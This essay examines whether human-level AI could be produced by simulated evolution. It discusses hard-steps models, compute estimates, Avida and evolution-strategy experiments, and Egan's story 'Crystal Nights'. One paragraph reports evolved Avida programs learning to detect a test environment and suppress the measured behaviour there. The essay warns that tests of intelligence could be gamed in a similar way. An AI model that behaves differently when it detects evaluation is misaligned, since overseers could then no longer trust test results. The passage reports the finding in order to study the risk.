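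Crows, elephants and humans may also all owe their large brains to a more recent accident, the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Older measurements of fossil skulls suggest that brains hardly grew relative to bodies during most of the dinosaurs' era, then grew quickly after the impact. The impact may have removed something that had limited their growth. Octopuses leave few fossils, so nobody knows whether they fit this pattern.

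Animal intelligence may also be of a kind that doesn't lead to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. No other living species has human-level intelligence, which might suggest that the last step was hard. This is weak evidence, though, since the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and all the other hominins are gone.

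Shulman leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from an animal like the ancestral worm. There may be a hard evolutionary step between the intelligence of crows or apes and that of humans. Or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and we find such a worm in our ancestry because only worms like it have descendants intelligent enough to ask how intelligence evolved.

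### Picking locks against the clock

The dates of evolutionary events provide separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. If intelligence usually takes much less time than a planet has, we should have appeared much earlier. It would be a remarkable coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long as a star lasts, because evolution and the burning of stars have little to do with each other. Carter preferred the remaining option, that intelligence usually takes far longer than any planet has. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the rare exceptions tend to produce it late.

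Carter explained the long time intelligence took to evolve by a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with locks. Each person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another, and we hear only about those who succeed. The expected times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful run, the sorted times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took noticeably less time than the three hard ones, which all took about the same time. If one of the hard locks had an expected time of a million years, it would still take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the runs we hear about. The time left over at the end of the hour is, on average, about as long as the time spent on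 each hard lock.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order, and that each has a small constant chance per year, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The probability that all of them happen within t years is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × t^n ÷ n!.

Among planets that succeed before their habitable period T ends, the fraction that finish by time t is (t/T)^n. The λs cancel, so the dates contain some information about the number of hard steps but almost none about how hard they were.

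Earth had been habitable for about 4.4 billion years when humans appeared and probably has about 1.1 billion left, so we arrived about 80% of the way through its habitable period. If evolving intelligence takes one hard step, 80% of the planets that produce it would do so at least this early. With seven hard steps, the figure is 0.8^7, or 21%, which is Hanson's result. Shulman and Bostrom use this to argue for fewer than eight hard steps, but an outcome with a 21% chance isn't very surprising. The figure falls to about 5% only with 13 steps, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis that allows up to 12.

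The limit on the number of hard steps depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter first assumed that life could last as long as the Sun does, which left room for only one or two hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives newer estimates of another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.9 billion years, the chance of our evolving as early as we did with seven hard steps falls to about 8%.

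The model rules out some kinds of luck. Hundreds of hard steps would have pushed our arrival almost to the end of the habitable period, so a long series of lucky events can't have sped up the whole history of brains. The model can't rule out another kind of luck, in which a planet has only one chance to evolve a good design and usually misses it. Suppose that a poor design for a nervous system usually evolves within 10 million years and then occupies every niche, while a good design would take 10 billion years to appear. The good design comes first on about one planet in a thousand. When it does, it appears within about 10 million years, because otherwise the poor design would have evolved first.

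A lucky step of this kind looks quick and easy in the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom mention such dead ends in a footnote, and *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that the genetic code may be an example. Simpler codes may have been easier to reach but less able to support complex life. The paper describes this idea as speculative, but it weakens any argument that a step was easy because it happened quickly.

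### Rare accidents or late oxygen

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and estimated how hard they were, whereas Carter had assumed the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Their largest model has four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. At first, they treated every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10^19 years as equally likely for the expected wait at each transition. They then updated on the dates when the transitions happened on Earth, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a planet where they all happened in time.

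| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all four transitions | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Worse than 1 in 10^12 | 61% | 98.6% |
| Worse than 1 in 10^24 | 29% | 89% |

The dates rule out very short expected waits, because a transition that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. They don't rule out very long ones, because the probability of the observed dates approaches a constant above zero as the expected waits grow. How pessimistic the answer is therefore depends on the longest expected wait the model allows. A model with three transitions would have to cap each expected wait at 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that a planet's chance of evolving intelligence is better than one in ten.

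They think such a cap would be unrealistically low, and their argument is good when applied to the origin of life. A protein of 300 units can fold in more than 10^285 ways, and before life began there was no natural selection to favour proteins that fold reliably. The argument is much weaker for brains, which evolved when selection was already at work. Language may be an exception. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest it might have required a particular combination of mutations that were useless on their own, but they acknowledge that others think it evolved gradually, as eyes did.

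Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examined five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for calling it hard, but other origins may have left no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic organelles from bacteria about 100 million years ago, in much the same way as the ancestors of plants had over a billion years ago. Biologists had long thought this happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

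A successful new form of life can also prevent similar forms from arising later, either by occupying the niche or by changing the planet. For instance, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues propose an environmental explanation for why humans appeared so late. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere didn't reach this reliably until about 400 million years ago. Humans couldn't have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, however easily intelligence evolves. Oxygen is therefore a good reason for the delay, which Carter had written was hard to explain.

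This doesn't show that the remaining steps were easy, and Mills and colleagues say that they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we arrived 29% of the way through it. That is unremarkable if the window contained one hard step. It is a little surprising if there were two, because the chance of arriving so early would be 8%. For a single step, the expected wait that best fits our arrival date makes that date only about a third more probable than an arbitrarily long expected wait does, so this one date is very little evidence about how hard the step was.

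Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of this by making the last two transitions impossible until oxygen levels had risen and vertebrates had reached the land. This made short waits more plausible, but they still assigned over 60% of the probability to planets with a chance below one in 10^12. As before, this result depends heavily on the range of waits they initially allowed.

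Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, discuss the reassessment and propose that two steps were hard after all: the genetic code and symbolic language. Both need a code and something that can interpret it, and neither is much use without the other. Cells read genes with molecular machinery that the genes specify, so the two had to develop together. In their game-theoretic model, only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition. They present this as a conjecture, and the model doesn't estimate how many planets would get through.

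### Which stretches were easy

The evidence is uneven across evolutionary history, and so is its importance to an engineer.

| Stretch | Evidence | How hard it may have been | Must an engineer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life and the genetic code | One known origin, early in Earth's history | Anything from easy to extraordinarily hard | No |
| Complex cells | One surviving lineage, after about two billion years | Equally open | No |
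| Multicellular bodies | Over 40 separate origins | Easy in general, less certain for animals | No |
| First nervous systems | One origin, or possibly two | Open | Only if the starting network has to evolve |
| Simple nervous systems to crows and octopuses | Several separate lineages | Fairly easy, given the right ancestor | Yes |
| Crows or apes to humans | One surviving case | Open | Yes |

Life may have appeared within a few hundred million years of the first oceans. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could still be rare despite this early date, which people often take as a sign that life starts easily. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach the same conclusion unless life began within about five million years of Earth becoming habitable. The odds of life starting don't affect the evolution anchor, because Cotra's count starts with the first neurons. Even if those odds were one in 10^100,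 the estimate of 10^41 FLOP would need no correction for luck as long as everything after the first nervous system was easy.

The last stretch, from the intelligence of other animals to that of humans, matters most. According to a review that Mills and colleagues quote, every higher mental ability in humans has a precursor in other animals. Prokopenko and colleagues reply in effect that language is different in kind, since it uses arbitrary symbols, complex grammar and references to things that aren't present. If they are right, luck may have played a large part very late in the evolution of intelligence. An engineer might avoid relying on that luck by giving the evolving creatures an existing human language, although they would still need brains capable of learning it.

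### Correcting the estimates for luck

Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that forecasts based on evolution had mostly ignored selection effects. Under the hard-steps model, hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived only about six million years ago, so Xu considered it unlikely that scaling up the brain since then involved any hard steps. Erdil, whose energy-based estimate of 10^45 FLOP came from the same discussion of luck, made a similar argument about apes and humans but was unsure of it.

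The argument works only if the step couldn't have happened before our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last one produced humans, the chance that it came within six million years of the fourth is about half a percent. But a rare change that turns an animal brain into a human one might have been possible in many earlier species. If it could have happened at any time since our last common ancestor with octopuses, the wait was 560 million years, and the chance of a wait no longer than that is 42%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude, more cautiously, that at most one hard step has happened since the split from chimpanzees.

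Erdil also tried to calculate a correction. The obvious method is to divide the computation by the probability of success, as in the one-in-a-million example. He noticed that this can greatly overestimate the computation needed, because a simulation doesn't have to stop when a real planet would become uninhabitable. If evolution had completed three of five hard steps by the time the oceans would boil, the simulation could keep running from there instead of starting over.

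The t^n rule means that doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2^n, where n is the number of hard steps. Erdil assumed ten hard steps and used Hanson's model of the spacing of alien civilisations to get a 10^-20 chance that a planet produces intelligence within ten billion years. Running the simulation 100 times longer multiplies that chance by 100^10, or 10^20, which makes success likely. The correction for luck is therefore a factor of 100 instead of 10^20. It would be 10^10 with two hard steps and the full 10^20 with one.

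The t^n rule starts to fail as success becomes likely, and Erdil left out some smaller terms. If the ten steps are equally hard, a more exact calculation gives a factor of about 200, which would raise 10^41 FLOP to 2 × 10^43 FLOP. This is a modest correction for this subject, but extra processors wouldn't shorten the run because the generations still have to happen in sequence.

Assuming that the steps are equally hard also lowers the correction. If nine of the steps are only slightly hard and the tenth accounts for nearly all of the 10^-20, the correction is close to 10^20 again. The fossil record would look much the same either way. The calculation also covers the whole history of life, but only the steps after the first neurons affect Cotra's figure.

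We can make a rough estimate for those later steps by assuming that exactly one hard step lies between the first nervous systems and people, and that its expected wait falls in the range Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed. The dates rule out waits much shorter than a few hundred million years, so the expected wait lies between about 3 × 10^8 and 10^19 years, with each order of magnitude roughly equally likely. The median is about 6 × 10^13 years, 100,000 times as long as nervous systems have existed, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10^46 FLOP. If we cap the expected wait at 10^11 years instead, the estimate rises only about tenfold.

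## Experiments with artificial evolution

A designer can lower these estimates by searching more efficiently than nature did, while luck can only raise them. Half a trillion dollars would rent about 10^30 FLOP in 2026. Better search would have to reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by eleven orders of magnitude to fit that budget, and Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons by between fourteen and fifteen.

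Of the savings that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, five orders of magnitude would leave both totals far too large to run, and ten would almost make Cotra's feasible. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the run with simple neurons to 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about eight hours on a single H100 chip.

### Where natural selection wastes effort

Most selection in nature has little to do with intelligence. Parasites evolve ways around their hosts' immune systems and the hosts evolve new defences, but neither side gains a lasting advantage. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race. Shulman and Bostrom count it as waste, along with the food and slow growth that a larger brain requires. Dangerous surroundings also weaken selection for intelligence, because an animal that will probably be eaten within a week gains little from being able to learn. Weak selection makes each improvement spread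 slowly, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

Natural selection keeps no record of past mutations, so it repeats lethal ones and can't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. It also gets stuck at local optima, which are designs that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists further away. A programmer who notices this can raise the mutation rate for a while or add easier tests that lead towards the better design.

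We can't multiply these savings together, because they overlap. A program that selects only for intelligence, for example, already uses no computation to evolve immune systems. Some of the apparent waste may also have been useful. In 2014, Luis Zaman and colleagues added parasites to a population of evolving computer programs. The hosts evolved more complex functions than hosts that evolved alone, because the parasites kept creating new problems for them. A designer who removes every arms race has to supply those problems some other way.

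### How much a generation can learn

Selection acts only through which individuals reproduce, and this limits how much it can change a population in one generation. If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, selection picks half of the children, which carries one bit of information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, concludes that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation. Selection has to use much of this capacity to remove harmful copying errors before it can add anything new. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10^8 per generation, so a genome with 10^8 useful bases gains about one harmful error per generation.

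The physicist David MacKay calculated a much higher limit for populations that reproduce sexually. In his model, every gene has a good and a bad version, and an organism's fitness is the number of good versions it has. Only the fitter half of the offspring survive in each generation.

Take a genome of 10,000 genes, half of them good. With sex, a child gets each gene at random from one parent or the other, so the number of good genes varies among children roughly as the number of heads varies in 10,000 coin tosses. The standard deviation is

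√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50 genes.

The top half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the first round of selection adds about 40 good genes. The gain then settles at around 31 per generation because selection reduces the variation.

Without sex, a child is a copy of its parent apart from new mutations, and once most genes are good, most mutations do harm. A high mutation rate produces more variation but lowers average fitness. When three quarters of the genes are good, the mutation rate that best balances these effects adds only about half a good gene per generation.

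The advantage of sex grows with the length of the genome. A population with G genes needs roughly G generations without sex, and 2.5 × √G with it, to go from half the genes being good to nearly all of them. If we use Baum's figure of 80 million bits for the program in human DNA and treat each bit as a gene, this would take 80 million generations without sex and about 22,500 with it.

The second figure is probably far too optimistic for brains. The sexual population in MacKay's model adapts quickly because each good gene helps by the same amount whatever the other genes are, so selection can improve thousands of them at once. But the parts of a brain depend on each other, and a gene for a better eye is little use to an animal whose brain can't process what the eye detects. When the dependence is strong, shuffling two parents' genes can also break up combinations that worked.

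Even the pessimistic limit suggests that evolution involved far more animals than necessary. Picking the best of N candidates yields at most log₂ N bits of information, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates and 70 bits for Cotra's 10^21 nematodes. So 10^18 times as many animals provide at most seven times as much information per generation. Large populations help more when progress requires a very rare mutation. A mutation that happens once in 10^15 births would take about 10^12 generations to appear in a population of 1,000, but would appear in the first generation of a population of 10^21.

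Suppose that progress never depends on such rare events, that selection gains one useful bit per generation, and that each generation has 1,000 candidates. Cotra's figure for a brain that grows up over 32 years is 10^24 FLOP. Giving every candidate that much computation would take

8 × 10^7 generations × 10^3 candidates × 10^24 FLOP ≈ 10^35 FLOP.

This is six orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor, even though it includes a human-sized brain and a human-length education for every creature, even the earliest and simplest. Using smaller brains for the early creatures would reduce it further. The weak point is the assumption that every generation makes progress, which requires a path of small improvements and a test that can detect each one.

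### Rewarding the intermediate steps

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much such a path matters. They used Avida, a software world where small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each program's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Fifteen of the ancestor's 50 instructions were needed for copying, and the other 35 did nothing.

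Programs that performed logic functions on 32-bit strings received extra processing time, so they reproduced faster. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1, and a program needs at least five NANDs to build EQU. The simplest functions doubled the processing time a program received, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

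Every population had 3,600 programs and ran for about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's rate of reproduction. Lenski and colleagues varied only which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more genomes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million for populations also rewarded for intermediate functions. No particular intermediate function was essential, since EQU evolved in at least one population whichever one or two went unrewarded. The designer therefore didn't need to know the exact route to EQU, as long as enough intermediate functions were rewarded.

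The 50 populations without intermediate rewards tried about 1.1 × 10^9 genomes and never evolved EQU. A method that averages about three successes in that many attempts would still produce none 5% of the time. The fully rewarded populations succeeded 23 times in 6.1 × 10^8 attempts, so the data show, at about 95% confidence, that intermediate rewards made success at least 13 times as frequent. This is only a lower bound. The true factor may be enormously larger, since there are about 5.6 × 10^70 genomes of length 50 and building EQU from the ancestor takes at least 16 mutations.

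Immediately discarding every program worse than its parent would have saved computation, but it would also have lost some of the lineages that evolved EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. In one successful population, EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. The change just before it had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried that genome. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU.

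A danger of direct selection is that programs can evolve to pass a test without having the tested trait. Charles Ofria, who helped run the 2003 experiment, once tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving faster reproduction. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed the ones that had sped up. The programs soon evolved to recognise the test environment from its inputs and stop copying themselves there, while reproducing quickly in the main world. Programs could presumably evolve to pass a test of intelligence in a similar way.

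### Random nudges and gradients

Avida's designers could wait for random mutations because the genomes were short. Modern neural networks have billions of parameters, and developers usually train them by gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, using about as much computation as two extra runs of the network. Natural evolution had no equivalent way to calculate how small changes to a genome would affect fitness.

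An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm for long lists of numbers. Starting from one set of parameters, it makes n copies, adds a different random nudge to each, scores the results, and then moves the original towards the nudges that scored well:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score × nudge).

The method works even when no gradient exists, because it doesn't require an explanation of why a small change helped. It is more efficient than natural selection in one respect, because it combines information from all the candidates, including the bad ones.

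Evolution strategies become less efficient as the number of parameters grows. With d parameters, only about 1/d of a random change's squared length lies along the direction of fastest improvement. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of evolution strategies for language models, gives the corresponding noise factor for a matrix with m rows and n columns as mn + 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 17 million. If every direction mattered equally, an evolution strategy would need millions of trial runs to match a single use of backpropagation. By the same reasoning, the disadvantage would be 14 orders of magnitude for Cotra's brain-sized network, which has 3 × 10^14 parameters.

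Measured differences in computation have been far smaller. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues trained networks to play Atari video games and to make a simulated humanoid walk. On most of the games, their evolution strategy matched A3C, a gradient-based method that learns from rewards, but used three to ten times as much game experience. Each unit of experience took about a third of the computation because the evolution strategy skips backpropagation, so in total it needed roughly 1 to 3.3 times as much computation as A3C. With roughly equal computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

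Salimans and colleagues explained why the number of parameters can overstate a problem's difficulty. Giving a simple model a second copy of all its inputs doubles its parameters but makes the problem no harder. The difficulty depends on the number of directions in which changing the parameters affects the result, which may be much smaller. Games that reward a player only at the end also give gradient methods very noisy information, which removes much of their advantage over evolution.

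Learning to predict text is a better test of that advantage, since every character provides a precise error to learn from. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with evolution strategies, using up to 1,048,576 nudged copies per update. To make this practical, they built each nudge from two thin matrices instead of one full one, which lets a chip evaluate many copies together. For billion-parameter models, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

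The model trained with evolution strategies reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of how badly it predicts the next character, while a comparison model trained with backpropagation reached 3.58. The evolved model was slightly better, but its largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models also had different designs, so we can't use that ratio to estimate how much more compute it takes to train without gradients. Both scores are poor, since a table of how often each letter follows another does about as well on ordinary English. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much compute evolution strategies would need to train a useful language model.

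### Fine-tuning

Evolution strategies do much better when the network has already learned a lot. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to seven pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard gradient-based methods for training language models on rewards, and gave every method the same number of practice evaluations.

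The evolution strategy did best on every model. It raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. On the smallest model, PPO and GRPO reached at most 0.5% accuracy, while the evolution strategy reached 14.4%. In most cases, it matched the gradient methods' final accuracy with less than a fifth as many evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for the evolution strategy throughout, so poor tuning of those two methods is unlikely to explain the gap.

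Such a large advantage may be specific to this kind of task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies directly with GRPO and reports similar accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues also describe their version of evolution strategies as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

Qiu and colleagues used a surprisingly small population. They searched a space with billions of dimensions using only 30 slightly and randomly altered copies of the model per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks a thousand times smaller. They suggest that only a few directions matter in a pretrained model. Baum gives a similar account of the *ey* gene, which let random changes rearrange whole eyes. Pretraining likewise fills a network with useful parts, so a small random change has a reasonable chance of affecting how well the model reasons.

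But gradient descent built the pretrained networks used in the fine-tuning experiments. A re-run of evolution from simple nervous systems would have no such network, and producing one is most of the task. The fine-tuning results show that selection can take little computation once the search has a good representation, as Baum would have predicted, but not how much computation it takes to find that representation.

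### Hobbhahn's discount

Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Ahuja and Schmidt list the same inefficiency as a reason to expect a smaller computation requirement, but they don't quantify it.

Cotra's hypothesis is that human methods will be about as efficient as natural selection. If developers can use gradients, and gradients are much more efficient than selection, the hypothesis is probably false, and its weight should move to anchors that need less computation. The text prediction evidence and the argument from the number of directions support this. The fine-tuning and Atari results don't, but they compare gradients with evolution strategies, and natural selection is cruder than either. I find the discount reasonable, though we can't determine from the experiments whether 3% is better than 5%.

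The same inefficiency has the opposite effect on the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Someone who plans to build AI by running evolution can't assume that the greater efficiency of gradient methods will reduce the computation needed unless the plan uses them. It could use them for part of the work, for example by evolving a network's structure and training its parameters with backpropagation during each simulated lifetime. The evolved structure would then correspond to the genome, and the training to learning. Candidates might need much less experience, but the programmer would have replaced the learning method that evolution had to invent.

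### Mutations written by a language model

Another way to improve on random mutation is to have a language model propose the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs and their scores. It repeatedly picks some of the better programs and prompts a language model to improve on them. A separate evaluator then runs the new program and records its score.

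AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Its predecessor, FunSearch, typically used millions of proposals from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands and could edit much longer programs. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, released later in 2025, improved on AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 26 circles packed in a square after about 150 proposals. That is roughly 10,000 times fewer than FunSearch used, although on a different problem and with better language models.

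Proposing a mutation with a language model takes far more computation than generating a random one. If the model performs 2 × 10^11 operations per word fragment and writes 10,000 fragments, one proposal takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Simulating a nematode's nervous system for the three and a half days it takes to mature requires only 3 × 10^9 FLOP, so the computation for one proposal could instead test several hundred thousand random mutants. For a brain of human size, one day of testing takes about 10^20 FLOP, and the proposal adds almost nothing. Guided mutation therefore saves the most computation when each test is large, and a search for human-level intelligence would use nearly all its computation on such tests.

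These systems have also begun to work on AI itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent rewrites its own program, and an archive keeps the versions that work. The agent's score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. Evolution improved the agent's tools and procedures, such as how it edits files and checks several attempts at a solution, but did not change the language model inside it.

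Using such results to estimate how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence from nothing would be circular, because the mutations come from a system that learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The results fit better with the argument from problem difficulty, in which engineers use whatever knowledge they have. If a language model can propose good designs for minds, its developers may not need evolution for much longer.

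### Worlds without a target

AlphaEvolve needs a score for every program. Researchers in artificial life often try to do without one. They build a simulated world in which things reproduce and compete, then watch whether complexity keeps growing. Natural evolution had no score for intelligence either, so a simulated world where complexity did keep growing would be the closest thing to a small-scale re-run.

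In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that such a world does not need to start with a self-copying ancestor. They began with about 130,000 random 64-byte strings. At every step, the simulation joined two strings, ran the result as code that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. Although the system had no explicit reward for copying, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the population in about 40% of runs.

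This is a striking result about the origin of life, but an engineer could write a self-copying program by hand, as Avida's designers did. The evolution anchor starts much later, with the first neurons. An artificial world could reduce that estimate only if simple creatures in it evolved towards learning and planning, and the replicators in the soup neither learned nor planned.

One obstacle is that evolving programs can run out of problems to solve. In the Avida population whose history Lenski and colleagues traced, every program in the line of descent from the 306th genetic change onwards performed all nine rewarded functions. After that, a program could gain only by copying itself more efficiently, because the simulated world rewarded no other functions. More computation would have produced more generations of programs performing the same nine. Parasites extend the process, but the simulated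 world limits what they can do to their hosts. On Earth, a new kind of animal becomes food, competition or shelter for others, so the number of useful skills grows.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the search for richer worlds. They used models trained on images and text, rather than a human observer, to look through many simple simulations and judge which were interesting, meaning that they kept producing new-looking patterns. A pattern that looks new may have nothing to do with intelligence, so the method could at best suggest which simulations are worth running for longer.

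### From narrow tasks to general intelligence

The total computation for an evolutionary search is the number of candidates multiplied by the computation needed to test each one. Experiments on narrow tasks mostly show how to reduce the number of candidates. Their tests can be very short. In Avida, the ancestral program took 189 instructions to produce a child, and its logic functions could be checked almost instantly. A test for general intelligence has to check whether a candidate can learn unfamiliar things over a long period, and shortening the test makes it easier to pass by some trick. If each test has to be a thousand times as long, a thousandfold reduction in the number of candidates leaves the total computation unchanged.

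The experiments count against the idea that evolution needs populations as large as nature's. A few thousand programs evolved the logic function EQU, and 30 copies were enough to improve a language model with billions of parameters. On both tasks, small improvements could raise the score. Convergent evolution suggests that a similar path of small, rewarded improvements leads as far as the brains of crows and octopuses, but an experiment on logic functions can't show whether that path continues to human-level intelligence.

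The measured savings are also much smaller than the argument needs. Intermediate rewards improved Avida's success rate by a factor of at least 13, and the comparison on text prediction gave a factor of 180, which partly reflects differences between the models. Even if we could multiply these factors, they would save between three and four orders of magnitude, and Cotra's total would have to fall by eleven to be affordable. The rest would have to come from shorter tests and from using fewer and smaller animals, as in the calculation that gave 10^35 FLOP. Those savings are plausible, but they depend on a graded series of tests for general intelligence that can't be passed by exploiting flaws in the tests, and nobody has yet used such a series to evolve anything.

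## Engineered evolution in Egan's "Crystal Nights"

In Greg Egan's science fiction story "Crystal Nights" (2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff evolves simulated creatures by setting them harder and harder challenges. He expects a war between superhuman minds and wants to evolve some that will take his side. In about two years, his creatures become at least as intelligent as chimpanzees.

"Crystal Nights" is fiction, so it can't show that any of this would work, but Egan describes the hardware, methods and dates in enough detail to estimate how much computation the project would need and to see which assumptions put that estimate so far below Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

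### The crystal

Cliff's computer is a "three-dimensional photonic crystal" five centimetres square and five millimetres thick. Every component is optical, and each crystal costs about half a billion dollars. Egan never describes it as a quantum computer, though people sometimes do. The confusion may come from "Singleton", a story in the same collection that features a quantum computer, according to Risingshadow's listing for *Crystal Nights and Other Stories*.

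Cliff demonstrates the crystal to Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher he hopes to hire. The first benchmarks are so fast that she guesses the building is full of networked processors. She then runs programs in which each step depends on the result of the step before, so extra processors can't help. The speed stays the same, which convinces her that the crystal is a single processor.

Sequential speed is useful for evolution because parents have to live before their offspring can, but Cliff needs only a fairly modest amount of it. To run life a million times faster than normal, a program that updates each neuron once per simulated millisecond has to finish an update every nanosecond, or every four clock cycles of a 4-gigahertz chip. Ordinary processors could come close if each handled only a tiny part of the simulation and they could exchange results quickly enough, but the hard part is doing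 this for every neuron of every creature at once.

### Beads, culls and famines

The creatures, called Phites, look like crabs and live on a simulated planet called Sapphire. The planet has a simplified version of video-game physics, and its stars are only a backdrop. Living things there have "beads" instead of cells. These are small spheres with a few simple properties and no internal chemistry. Beads don't mutate. They multiply in plants, and animals get them by eating.

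Beads are large enough for a Phite to see, and Phites can rearrange the ones in their own bodies. Two parents pool their spare beads and sculpt an infant, partly by copying each other's current bodies. A parent can therefore pass on improvements it has made during its life, which doesn't happen with genes.

Phites also copy other species. In one scene, five blue crabs open up a live pink one to study the breathing organs that help pinks in thin mountain air. A few blues will try the design, and if it works the whole tribe will adopt it. The pinks had earlier evolved bodies that turn to mush at death, which stopped rivals from studying their corpses.

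Copying of this kind avoids one of the main limits on natural selection, which can change a population only through differences in who reproduces. A useful organ can spread through a tribe of Phites within a generation and then jump to another species. Bacteria also swap genes between species, but they don't inspect a neighbour and choose what to take. It is less clear that copying would speed up the evolution of brains, because an animal can see the shape of a lung more easily than it can tell which neural connections make a rival clever. In the story, the Phites improve their own brains only much later, after thousands of small experiments whose effects they could feel.

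Cliff and his chief engineer, Lucien Crace, also select Phites from outside the simulation. After the dissection, they erase ten million Phites and let the few thousand blues and pinks from that region repopulate the planet. Cliff spares the pinks because he expects competition to keep the blues sharp, which preserves an arms race that a more single-minded designer might have removed.

Such a cull, which picks a few thousand creatures out of ten million, provides only about 12 bits of information. If Cliff did one every day for two years, his choices would add up to less than 10,000 bits, compared with Baum's estimate of 80 million for the program in human DNA. The culls could still be very useful because they stop the crystal from wasting time on unpromising species, but the design of a brain has to come from the selection and copying between culls.

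Culling also risks destroying a lineage that looks poor but would have done well later. Cliff partly guards against this by storing enough information to resurrect lost species. Several times, he rewinds Sapphire's history and tries a different path. Natural selection cannot do this, and it is probably the easiest of his methods to copy, since any simulation can save its state.

Cliff's last method is to design environments that reward particular skills. When the Phites have tools but no language, he and Crace blight their main crops and introduce new foods that take planning to obtain, such as a plant that is edible only after complicated processing or a clever and dangerous prey animal. Group after group starves, and Crace replaces each one with mutated relatives, because otherwise the planet would be empty within a few days of real time. Cliff eventually stops pretending to know what will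 work and tests one random mutation after another.

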